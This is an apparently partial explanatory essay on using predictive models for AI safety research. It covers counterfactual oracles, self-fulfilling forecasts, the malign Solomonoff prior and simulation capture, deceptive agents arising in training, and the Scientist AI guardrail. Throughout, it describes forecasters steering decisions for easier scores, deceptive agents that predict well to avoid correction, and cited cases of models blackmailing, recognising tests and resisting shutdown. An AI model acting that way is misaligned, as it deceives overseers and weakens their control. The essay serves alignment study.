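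The remark also assumes that each model helps, which is still in question. Predicted papers improve the odds only if they contain good ideas, and predicting success doesn't produce good ideas. If success instead depended on the forecast, as in the earlier example, repeated predictions would settle at 50%. johnswentworth replied that he had intentionally left fixed points out of the post because they are complicated and affect different schemes differently.

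In the extreme case, users publish whatever the model writes. Any paper it predicts then appears, so a flawed proof is as accurate a prediction as a correct one. Chains of predictions have a related problem, because each output becomes part of the next question. A model that optimized its score over the whole chain could start with a dull research program whose later papers are easy to predict.

### Answers that nobody reads

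In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which chooses each answer as if nobody will read it. Some answers, chosen at random, stay hidden until the outcome is known, and developers score and update the oracle only on those.

Suppose the research program would have a 30% chance of success if nobody saw a forecast. The oracle then does best by reporting 0.3. If people read this forecast, the true chance rises to 34%, so the forecast is slightly wrong about the real world, but the oracle gains nothing by exaggerating it. This behavior is desirable for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can then prevent from coming true. It is also desirable for somebody who wants to read the papers that researchers would have written without the oracle's help.

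Training this way is slow. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred and each question takes a year to resolve, a hundred questions provide one training example after a year. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. In the original design, users who don't get an answer may also rephrase the question and ask again. If they act on the second answer, the oracle influences the outcome used to score the hidden one.

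A user can try to get the same effect from a language model with a prompt. Describing a world where people ignore powerful predictive models is risky, because that is unlikely and the model may infer that a misaligned AI has taken over. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people instead commit to obeying a truly random number generator, such as a quantum device, and that the prompt include a report of a draw that means "ignore the output". An AI could still fake such a report, even though it couldn't influence the draw itself.

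The formula from the previous section shows why the "ignore" result should be common. Assume a probability of 0.001 that a misaligned AI exists and would fake exactly this report. If the device gives "ignore" one time in ten, the AI's share after conditioning is about 1%, but if it does so one time in a thousand, the share is about 50%. Making "ignore" more common is safer, but people who keep their commitment must then discard more answers.

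### Predicting only the past

A prediction can't change events that have already happened, so the user could ask only about the period between the end of the training data and when the model was finished, or about an altered version of earlier events, within the limits described in the previous section.

The model also has to account for the fact that it isn't in the past itself, or it might treat its answer as something that people in that period will read. Even with no data about recent events, it can infer that they include its own creation. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might therefore predict only histories that lead to its creation. Since it may lack information about how long its development took, it could even predict that it already exists during that period, in which case its predictions would again include people reading its output.

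### Ignoring the consequences

It would be better if the model chose its predictions without considering their effects, whatever the question. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls this property consequence-blindness. Asking about an imaginary world does not guarantee it. A person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight knows both are fictional, but may still choose the answer that will impress friends. Similarly, a model could describe a world without AI but choose its description for the effect on real readers.

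The method that treats outcomes as given provides part of this property. It leads to accurate forecasts, and the model doesn't choose among fixed points to improve its score, but it still ends up at one of them. In the bank example, repeated updates from any forecast below 60% lead to a 10% chance of a run, and from any forecast above 60% they lead to 90%. The bank's survival may therefore depend on the model's initial forecast.

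Hubinger and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would reliably make a model fully consequence-blind, partly because a prediction can affect its own accuracy in many ways. It can change what readers do, which questions they ask next and what other AIs predict. A related approach, described in a later section, is to design training so that it never rewards a model for the effects of its deployed answers.

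### Forecasts for each option, and competing forecasters

Another approach is to ask what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example. A forecast of many cases always leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many infections, so neither forecast can be correct. But a forecaster can correctly predict few cases with distancing and many without it. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of response.

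Scoring a forecaster only on the project that gets funded gives it an incentive to influence the choice. Suppose a lab can fund project A, which has a 50% chance of success, or project B, which has a 25% chance, and will pick the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the lab picks A and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it falsely gives A a 20% chance, the lab picks B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because the lab doesn't run A.

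Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. They suggest scoring only the estimated error in the forecast and leaving out the unavoidable uncertainty. That change would make 0.5 the best report in the table above. But their methods for estimating the error need at least two outcomes from the same choice, and a lab usually runs a research program once.

Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. Steering the lab toward an easier project no longer helps a forecaster, because it makes the question easier for all of them. Suppose two forecasters both give project A only a 20% chance. If one switches to its honest forecast of 50%, and the lab uses the higher forecast for each project, the lab picks A. The honest forecaster's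 expected score is then 0.09, and the other's is -0.09.

Hudson proves that, under decision rules like this one, the lab picks its preferred option in every equilibrium and gets honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, zero-sum training kept networks from learning to steer the decision maker and reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. Using two different predictions from the same network worked better than removing the reward for steering.

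The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, but forecasters in research are far from knowing them. The options also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish, so the forecast can influence what the professor orders. A forecast for a research plan could likewise influence any experiments that the plan does not specify. The method can help a lab choose between plans with measurable results, but Hudson did not test it on models that write the research themselves.

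### When other AIs predict the predictor

Hiding one model's answers does little if people read another model's answers to the same question. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if its own answer will stay hidden but people will read the other's. In the earlier numerical example, each would report 0.1 plus 0.8 times the other's forecast. The only pair of forecasts consistent with this is 0.5 and 0.5, so the fixed point returns even though both designs work as intended.

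Neither oracle gains by exaggerating as long as it treats the other's forecast as fixed. But two oracles trained in similar ways may give similar answers, and one of them might take this into account. Choosing its own answer would then be like choosing both, which restores the incentive to push the forecast toward 0 or 1. The labs could use the same random draw, so that both answers stay hidden at the same time, but every lab with such a system would have to cooperate.

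The problem can arise even with a single oracle. If it predicts a world where it doesn't exist, the people there still have an important question and no answer, so they may build another oracle. The reader who commented on success as a fixed point similarly observed that conditioning on GPT-12 producing nothing leads to "the next slightly different attempt with GPT13". A reader of *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggested predicting a world where, as if by a law of nature, nobody can ever read any oracle's answers. That would remove the reason to build another one, but nobody in the discussion explained how to train a model to predict such a world.

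Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI systems at all, not even aligned ones. For a date in the recent past, requiring no powerful AI may differ little from requiring no misaligned AI. For 2050, a world without powerful AI may be so improbable that the appearance of one would suggest a misaligned AI had faked it.

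## What if the model suspects that its data come from a simulation?

The remedies so far assume that a model's data come from the real world. A model might also assign some probability to the data coming from a computer simulation of the world that somebody is running. If the simulation has matched reality up to now, the data contain no evidence against this. But whoever runs the simulation can change it at any time, and a model that gives this possibility substantial probability has to allow for such changes in its predictions.

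Hubinger and colleagues call this danger anthropic capture. Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from one's own position as an observer (the name has nothing to do with the company). If the model expects a future misaligned AI to run millions of simulations of a predictive model receiving the same inputs, it may conclude that it is probably in one of them, because it can't tell its own situation from theirs. Its best prediction is then whatever that AI would show it next. If a user asks for an alignment paper, the model outputs the paper that the AI would choose for people to read.

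Unlike a misaligned author inside the predicted world, who has to work within that world's physics, the operators of a simulation can make anything happen, including a sudden change to the world itself. They could therefore get the model to predict almost anything.

### Two ways to represent a camera

Whether a model is open to anthropic capture depends on how it represents its camera, the process that turns the world into its data. A model with a fixed camera represents one specific physical process, in which people write texts and a crawler collects them. It may leave details open, such as when the crawl ended, but it includes only physical processes that exist in today's world. A crawler inside a simulation is a different camera, so the model would have no reason to predict what that camera shows, even if it assigned 100% probability to such simulations existing.

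A model with an inferred camera estimates the source of its data along with other hidden states. That source could be the real crawler or a simulated one. Someone predicting tomorrow's reading on the thermometer outside the kitchen window thinks about the weather, but someone guessing the next number in an unexplained list might also wonder whether a friend made the numbers up.

As long as the simulation matches reality, both kinds of model make the same predictions and get the same training scores. The training data therefore can't determine which kind a developer gets.

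### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction, and it always infers its camera. It treats the data as a string of zeros and ones and considers every computer program that outputs a string beginning with those bits. The probability of a string *x* is

P(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), summed over all programs *q* whose output begins with *x*,

where ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. To predict the next bit after 0101, the method compares P(01010) with P(01011). A program that prints "01" forever is very short, so 0 is the more probable continuation.

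No computer can calculate this sum exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether a given one will ever output another bit. Theorists study it as a standard for what unlimited computation could achieve.

The formula contains no reference to a camera or a world. If the bits come from a camera on Earth, one program that outputs them computes the entire history of the universe and then extracts the camera's readings. Such a program could be surprisingly short, since its running time doesn't matter and a universe may have simpler starting conditions than a single room. But the program also has to specify where the camera is and how its readings become bits, which could take a long description. The formula compares this program with others that output the same bits only by length.

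### How outsiders could control the predictions

A predictor's prior is the set of weights it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior is "malign", meaning that beings with their own aims could control a substantial part of its predictions. Mark Xu expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). A later post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, names the two universes involved. In Predictoria, somebody uses the prior to make predictions, and in Adversaria, a civilization wants to influence those predictions.

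The argument starts from the fact that very short programs can produce rich universes. In Conway's Game of Life, a few fixed rules determine which cells on a grid live or die, and they can generate very complex patterns. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading bits from one cell at long intervals. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. These are guesses, since nobody knows which starting pattern would produce intelligent life.

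Suppose Adversaria is such a universe and its inhabitants discover how simple its laws are. They can infer that a short program produces everything they do, and that this program has some weight wherever anyone uses Solomonoff induction. They simulate other universes until they find Predictoria. Then they copy the data that the predictor there receives into a part of their own universe that a short program would be likely to read. The program "run Adversaria and read that part" predicts Predictoria's data perfectly. Adversaria's inhabitants keep copying the correct bits until the predictor faces an important decision. Then they write the answer that suits them instead.

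A program that goes through Adversaria can be shorter than a direct description because Adversaria's inhabitants find the camera, so the program needs no instructions for finding it. Xu compares this to an awkward programming language in which programmers must type every letter of code ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs in it is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and tell the language to run it, which bypasses any safety features the awkward language has.

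Adversaria's inhabitants can also choose their targets. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so some versions of the prior favor Adversaria more than others. Xu guesses that its inhabitants would care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and about one in a thousand decisions within those. Concentrating on these decisions multiplies their influence over them by a billion to a trillion, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

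### Objections to the argument

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions contains no instruction to lie. It only specifies a universe, and the inhabitants decide to lie once they exist. This is Xu's reply to the objection that such a program seems more complicated than one that keeps predicting correctly, and so should get less weight.

It is harder to explain how the inhabitants would know where to write. Nothing inside Adversaria shows which cell the program reads or whether a living cell counts as a one or a zero. By the time intelligent life appears, the simplest ways of reading the universe will also have output many bits that nobody controlled. Xu replies, following Christiano, that honest programs have a similar problem, because they also must specify a particular place and starting time. The program that reads the inhabitants' message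 only needs to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well, and the inhabitants can write their message in many likely places at once. This improves their chances but doesn't show that they would beat the honest programs.

The inhabitants would also need enormous computation to simulate other civilizations, and they couldn't simulate Solomonoff induction, since no computer can run it. They could study an approximation, but a practical one has to limit running time, and a program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants simulate another universe is extremely slow. The speed prior, a proposed alternative, penalizes a program by the logarithm of its running time, so each doubling adds about the same penalty as one extra bit of length. Xu thinks this might reduce the influence of simulated civilizations without removing it, since some universes might produce them quickly.

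Civilizations that want different things might cancel out each other's influence. But since weight falls exponentially with length, the simplest civilization could outweigh all the others. Xu adds that a hundred equally influential civilizations could each act with 1% probability, which would give each a hundredth of the benefit on average.

More recent posts have not settled the matter. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives the argument some credence because of what the post calls a "mistake" in the prior, but still expresses many reservations.

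*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* makes its argument with almost no reference to program lengths. It describes a superintelligent oracle that must advise humanity whether to fight a neighboring alien civilization or give in to its territorial demands. By ordinary reasoning, humanity should fight. But such decisions are rare in reality, and simulating one takes little compute because the simulation needs to contain only the oracle and its inputs. The oracle therefore concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It estimates that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, and would therefore show it a satisfied president if humanity gave in. So it predicts that giving in will turn out better.

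People who conclude that they are probably in a simulation can still act sensibly. The post's author puts a high probability on being in one but acts as if the world were real, because a decision matters far more in a real universe than in a short simulation. A pure predictor can't make this correction, because it reports what it will probably observe without considering how much each possibility matters. The post concedes that probably none of this matters in practice, "at least in the intermediate term", because truthful oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

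### Why better prompts don't help

The operators of a simulation could show the model the same signed endorsements or trusted date label that we might add to a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think conditioning is very unlikely to solve this problem. The random draw from the previous section also fails, because somebody simulating the world can choose the result of the draw. A lucky draw might even lead the model to assign a higher probability to a simulation.

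Improbable requests make the problem worse, for the same reason that they make a misaligned author more likely. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to its data coming from a simulation whose operators would produce any observation the user asks for. By the same formula as before, a request for an observation with a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the real world raises that probability to about 91%.

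The model's initial probability of a simulation therefore sets a minimum probability that a request must have to be safe, as the possibility of an existing misaligned AI also does. Asking about an earlier date can lower the minimum set by an existing AI, but Hubinger and colleagues see no similar way to lower this one. Users can only make their requests more probable, which limits the research they can ask for. If the model already assigns a high probability to a simulation, even an ordinary request is unsafe.

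As with a misaligned author, the evidence is weaker if the simulators have to guess the prompt. But the more useful a prompt is, the more reason the simulators have to prepare for it.

Improbable prompts can also make the people in the prediction suspicious. Hubinger and colleagues imagine running a company by having a model predict an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might notice that somebody is using his answers to run a company and conclude that he is in a simulation. The belief is harmless in itself, since some real people hold it too. But he might start choosing his answers to influence the people outside, and those answers would no longer be what the real Gates would say.

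### Does any of this apply to trained networks?

The commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* who suspected that an AI had staged Jermyn's two-thousand-year ban on machine learning was worried about the malign prior. The commenter argued that if a future is very unlikely given the present world, more of its probability comes from worlds with a different past, many of which may be dangerous. Jermyn replied that program length is irrelevant because the model's prior comes from the vast amount of data it has seen, and he saw no reason for that prior to give short descriptions more weight.

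The commenter's view assumes that a trained network resembles Solomonoff induction in considering a very wide range of sources for its data and favoring the simple ones. Today's networks do limited computation for each token and could not run Adversaria, but a review of Xu's post argues that a model wouldn't need to. The reviewer thinks three things are enough: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the model's own observations, and the ability to reason in general terms about which civilizations would run simulations. The reviewer also thinks every powerful AI, including one built from neural networks, needs the preference for simplicity.

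A skeptic replied that people don't reason this way, because they give more weight to concrete things in front of them than to remote speculation. The skeptic found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument. The reviewer said this was because the theory was undeveloped, and that people might find it more convincing if it could explain the exact values of physical constants that nothing else explained. The skeptic also asked whether a reviewer who had worked out the theory would side with the simulators, and if not, why an equally intelligent AI would.

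Jermyn's reply assumes that the data determine the prior, but a real crawler and a perfect simulation of one fit the data equally well. Which one the model favors depends on how the network generalizes, which its design and training also affect. His reply is more convincing against the claim that simulators dominate every unlikely world. A model trained on human writing has much evidence about how people behave and almost none about Adversaria. But that writing also includes discussions of the simulation hypothesis, so a capable model would probably not give the hypothesis a probability of zero.

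No experiment has settled the question, and the probabilities on both sides are guesses. Hubinger and colleagues see some hope that a network might not use capacity on considering simulations, because doing so doesn't improve its training score. But if training produces a general method of searching for explanations, that method will also find the simulation hypothesis. They also consider a model that recognizes the possibility but refuses to act on it, as somebody might refuse on principle to give in to blackmail. Producing such a model would probably require training something more like an agent, which the approach is meant to avoid.

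Ordinary testing is unlikely to show whether a model has a fixed or an inferred camera, because both kinds of model give the same answers until a model assigns a simulation enough probability to change its prediction. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that developers would probably need tools for examining the model's internals to be confident that it has a fixed camera.

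## Does training produce a model that only predicts?

The dangers described so far can arise even if a model is an honest predictor, but developers can't build one directly. They adjust a network's internal numbers until it predicts text well, and quite different mechanisms could produce those predictions. Hubinger and colleagues describe five that could still work in a very capable model.

| Mechanism | What it keeps track of | How it chooses an output |
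|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | One physical source of data, such as certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | Gives the most likely next observation |
| General inductor | Every possible source of its data, including simulations | Averages over the sources by how likely each one is |
| Agent minimizing its training error | Which texts would be in the training set | Picks the output with the lowest expected error |
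| Agent maximizing long-run accuracy | Future prompts and their correct continuations | May predict badly now to make later predictions easier |
| Deceptive agent | Progress toward an aim of its own | Picks whatever serves that aim, which during training means predicting well |

They also consider whether training might produce a loose collection of heuristics, but expect this kind of model to fall behind as models improve, because predicting people who plan seems to require some machinery for planning. Heuristics may still describe current models quite well. For example, the small model that learned to name a different current year didn't change its verb tenses to match, so it did not have a single coherent picture of the world.

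### Is prediction a simple goal?

Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue the goal that its training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues think this problem is easier for text prediction than for any other approach they know of that might be both safe and competitive.

Their main worry is a deceptive agent, which predicts well during training only to keep training from changing it. Such an agent could develop in two ways. A model might learn a rough substitute for the intended goal, then come to understand its training before training has corrected the substitute. It could then keep the substitute while complying with training. Or training might favor the simplest network that scores well, and a simple long-term goal might take less to specify than the one the developers wanted.

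Both routes depend on the intended goal being complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a model that knows everything about the world, because the model still needs a rule for which facts count as preferences. Predicting the next token, by contrast, is difficult almost entirely because it requires knowledge of the world, which a deceptive agent needs too. Beyond that knowledge, a predictor needs only a very short instruction to minimize its error, so an honest predictor may be no more complicated than the simplest deceptive agent.

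However, a predictor's goal is incomplete without a "camera", a rule for what counts as its data in unfamiliar cases, such as a future with no people left to collect any. The simplest rule is probably to consider every possible source, which produces a general inductor and the risk of anthropic capture described in the previous section. Excluding simulated sources makes the rule longer. A deceptive agent may not need such a rule, because it can work out in each situation which output serves its aim. But it does need a rule for measuring that aim in any possible world, which could be just as long.

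The argument therefore depends on the relative lengths of two short descriptions, which nobody has measured. If training favored short descriptions as strongly as Solomonoff induction does, even a small difference in length could decide the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting the data as simply as possible, which would shorten the description of the right camera.

They give two further reasons for optimism, each with a limit. First, text prediction offers little reward for understanding one's own situation, which a deceptive agent needs to understand. But this understanding helps a little, for example in predicting papers about AI models, so a capable model will probably acquire it eventually. Second, training on the next token doesn't directly reward planning ahead. But a model that predicts people must represent how they plan, and later training could repurpose that representation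 to plan the model's own outputs.

Asking for research from an imaginary world also makes deception easier, because nobody can compare the answer with what happened. Users could check whether the predicted world changes believably over time, but a deceptive model could wait for a question that nobody checks. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore rather prevent deceptive models than try to contain them.

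Even an honest predictor could cause harm while computing its predictions. To solve a hard problem, it might search through many possible programs and run a misaligned one. A well-intentioned agent would try to avoid this, but a pure predictor has no preference either way.

The argument gives good reason to think that prediction is easier to instill than "do what people want", but much less reason to expect that training will produce an honest predictor with a fixed camera.

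### What post-training changes

An earlier section showed that, in the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces the same result as conditioning the original model. The RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis, named by Hubinger and colleagues, is the hope that real training works this way. If it holds, a post-trained assistant is still a predictor, restricted to predicting a helpful character. Otherwise, the assistant may be an agent that optimizes for reward, and describing a different author in the prompt might not change its goal.

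Reinforcement learning might not produce a model that only predicts, for two reasons. First, a model that only has to produce one helpful character no longer needs the rest of its predictive machinery, so training could keep the character's planning and discard everything else. Second, a prompt supplies its condition from outside, but reinforcement learning has to store "a helpful author of this particular kind" in the weights. A simple aim combined with the ability to work out what raters want might take less space, so training could produce that instead. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training, or keeping the KL penalty, should help preserve the predictor.

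In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues called the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, including rewards for outcomes such as code that passes its tests. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both stages of training can create "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that nobody specified. Imitating human text can teach a model human drives, and rewarding answers for their effect on evaluators then favors answers that steer people.

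They cite a 2025 Anthropic report on simulated blackmail by its Claude 4 models, 2025 work by Abdelnabi and Salem on models that recognize tests and adjust their behavior, and a 2026 paper by Schlatter and others in which some leading models resisted shutdown while a task was unfinished.

Such behavior doesn't show which kind of system produced it. An agent that wants to finish its task would resist shutdown, but so would a predictor playing a character determined to finish. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues and by MacDiarmid and colleagues, described earlier, documents added to the training text changed how post-trained models behaved. This fits the character explanation better, because such documents should have less effect on an agent that simply pursued reward.

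Describing some post-trained models as predictors of a character is therefore still useful, at least for explaining how they generalize. But predicting future research requires a model that can accurately predict many different authors, and the experiments only tested how models behave as AI assistants. The character an assistant predicts is also usually an AI, which brings the risks described earlier. The method needs either a model without this post-training or a system designed to remain a predictor.

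### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI is the most developed design of the latter kind. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. Its core is a model called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A language model instead estimates which words are likely to come next, so it can correctly give a high probability to a false sentence that people often write.

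The Predictor's training data distinguishes facts from claims. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems enter as facts. Everything else enters as a record that somebody said something, with the source, place and date. Bengio and colleagues call this contextualization. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. That record is true whether or not the Earth does. Even "Hello!" becomes a true record once it includes who said it.

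Since most human writing would enter the training data as claims, a model could learn to predict only what people say. To prevent this, training has to include "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever somebody claims X. A second model, the Explainer, proposes this and other unobserved statements that might explain the data, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that one fact can explain laboratory measurements, papers by rival groups and articles in several languages, which would otherwise each need their own explanation.

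Bengio and colleagues assume that training will usually favor factual explanations for this reason, and they want experiments to test it. One test would be to ask the model about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, then repeat both questions in paraphrase and translation. The assumption is most doubtful where many people share a mistake, because the mistake can also explain many matching claims.

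The 2023 method only lets users condition on what a report says. If contextualization works, they could also ask the Predictor how likely a particular method is to work, or condition on the assumption that it does.

### A target that ignores consequences

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior:

P*ₙ*(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, *Dₙ*).

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context, *Dₙ* is a fixed dataset of *n* records, and P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world that gives more weight to shorter ones. The training error must be zero when the Predictor matches this posterior on every question it can receive, and positive otherwise. No computer can calculate the posterior exactly, so the Predictor only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call the target honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, not on any goal, though they can still be wrong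 if the data is poor.

They also require consequence-invariance, which means that training never favors a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also excludes choosing between saved versions of the model by their performance after release, which is one way selection could reward self-fulfilling predictions. Developers may record what happened after a release, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

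The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers by treating a published answer as an outside intervention and estimating what would follow. In the earlier example of a research program whose chances depend on the forecast, it could estimate what would happen after each possible forecast. Separate code would then find the only one that stays accurate once people read it. If there are several such forecasts, as in the bank run example, the code chooses between them by a written rule, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm, so the choice no longer depends on where training happened to start.

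Consequence-invariance formally requires training to treat a Predictor and its counterpart with future events relabeled alike, when the relabeling leaves the past and the prior unchanged. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast affects the direction. Swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged. A Predictor that is itself consequence-invariant can't push the number toward 5 from both sides, because any push toward 5 on one side of zero requires an equal push toward −5 on the other.

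But it could push the number toward zero, which the swap does not change. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyze. They acknowledge that the requirement is hard to test from a system's answers alone.

### Withholding dangerous answers

A Predictor without goals would answer a question about making poison as readily as one about rain. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing this estimate, the surrounding code checks how likely doing so is to cause a harm that the designers have specified. If that probability is 30%, the code withholds the 55% estimate and returns "noprediction".

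This check, called the guardrail, compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of releasing nothing. It measures each risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The code withholds the answer if the rise reaches a chosen threshold. This assumes that giving no answer is safe, which may not hold in an emergency.

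Answers that are acceptable individually could also add up to a dangerous result. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total risk of a deployment, but they leave open how to divide it among individual answers. For alignment research, the designers would have to specify which harms a flawed method might cause, and the guardrail would have to predict them.

### What the safety theorem bounds

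The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a Predictor that systematically underestimated harm could let dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above the limit for the whole deployment. The ideal posterior, rather than the Predictor, supplies the probabilities in this definition. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, states that at every step of training

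P(the current Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The Predictors that random initialization could produce can be sorted into narrow bands by training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous at any level of error, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common, the probability of getting one is at most 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. The proof takes only a few lines, but the bound is reassuring only if *C* and *R* are small.

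Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. But a single bias, such as trusting anything that sounds sympathetic, could cause most of these errors at once. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. In an appendix, they concede that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the necessary errors match patterns that networks produce easily.

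They expect *C* to be small because of consequence-invariance. If training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, training should not specifically favor dangerous Predictors. It could still favor them by accident if some property that improves predictions is also common among them.

Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive agent is a difficult case for both assumptions. It predicts well on purpose, so it could have almost as low an error as an honest Predictor. If deceptive agents are simple, they might make up a large share of the networks with low error, or training might find them easily. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an agent would have to give false answers about harm, and they require training to include enough questions about harm for those answers to raise its error. The increase could still be small if the agent gave false answers only to questions that rarely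 appeared in training.

They propose training many networks from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it. They offer a weaker result for readers who doubt the assumption about *C*. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the whole system is then safe if the posterior is safe with the same guardrail. This result does not protect against a dangerous Predictor partway through training.

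The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. It excludes errors caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, several interacting Predictors, and agents built around a Predictor. It also excludes data or a prior designed to cause harm. The probabilities come from the posterior, so a danger that the data doesn't reveal doesn't count. Contextualization exists only as a list of requirements, with no finished method for converting the world's text.

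The posterior could also contain the hostile simulators from the previous section. Bengio and colleagues answer that modeling a malicious agent is different from being one. If such an agent became the leading explanation of the data, users could find it by asking for explanations, and the guardrail would predict more harm and withhold more answers. This works only if the Predictor reports what is true rather than what its data will show next, which again depends on contextualization.

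### How it would produce research

In Scientist AI, ordinary code around the Predictor would manage the search for ideas, instead of a user asking for a paper from 2050. Bengio and colleagues call this code the scaffold. For a mathematical conjecture, for example, the Explainer could propose several proof sketches, and the Predictor would estimate whether each step holds and how likely the conjecture is given the whole sketch. The scaffold could then consult a database, run a simulation or call another AI model, and add the result to the context of the next question. New documents would first go through contextualization. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists AI safety among the fields where LawZero expects the system to help generate hypotheses.

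This avoids asking who wrote an imaginary paper, but it makes small errors in the Predictor matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scaffold generates 10,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. If the Predictor confidently endorses all 10, along with 0.5% of the false ones, the user gets about 60 hypotheses, about 50 of them false. Bengio and colleagues argue that unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare with enough training, but this applies to the questions as a whole, and a search picks out the few with the highest scores, where errors are more concentrated. People would still have to test the results.

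Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could, in principle, make ordinary next-token predictions by estimating how likely each continuation is. A user could therefore still use the older method of having it predict a researcher's future paper, but would face the earlier problems with AI authors.

### Predictor or agent?

Bengio and colleagues anticipate two objections to their distinction between predicting and acting. The first is that a system that minimizes prediction error might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that their training doesn't reward influencing the world. The second is that a capable network could develop an internal optimizer that nobody rewarded. Under the theorem, they argue, such an optimizer could cause the specified harm only through coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. They acknowledge that their checks might miss beliefs the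 Predictor can't express in words, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved.

A related objection is that useful research requires action, because someone has to choose experiments, ask questions and respond to the results. Bengio and colleagues agree that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't one. They want the system's goals in scaffold code that people can read and audit, while the Predictor only answers questions. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, developers should reward it for improving predictions and never for its effects on the world. They warn that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure they are trying to remove.

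Goals written in readable code are an improvement over goals hidden in a network's weights, but readable code can still carry out a harmful plan. A short program that generates thousands of plans and executes the one with the highest score is an agent, even if the scores are unbiased. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such systems to future work, but a system that does research by itself would probably be one.

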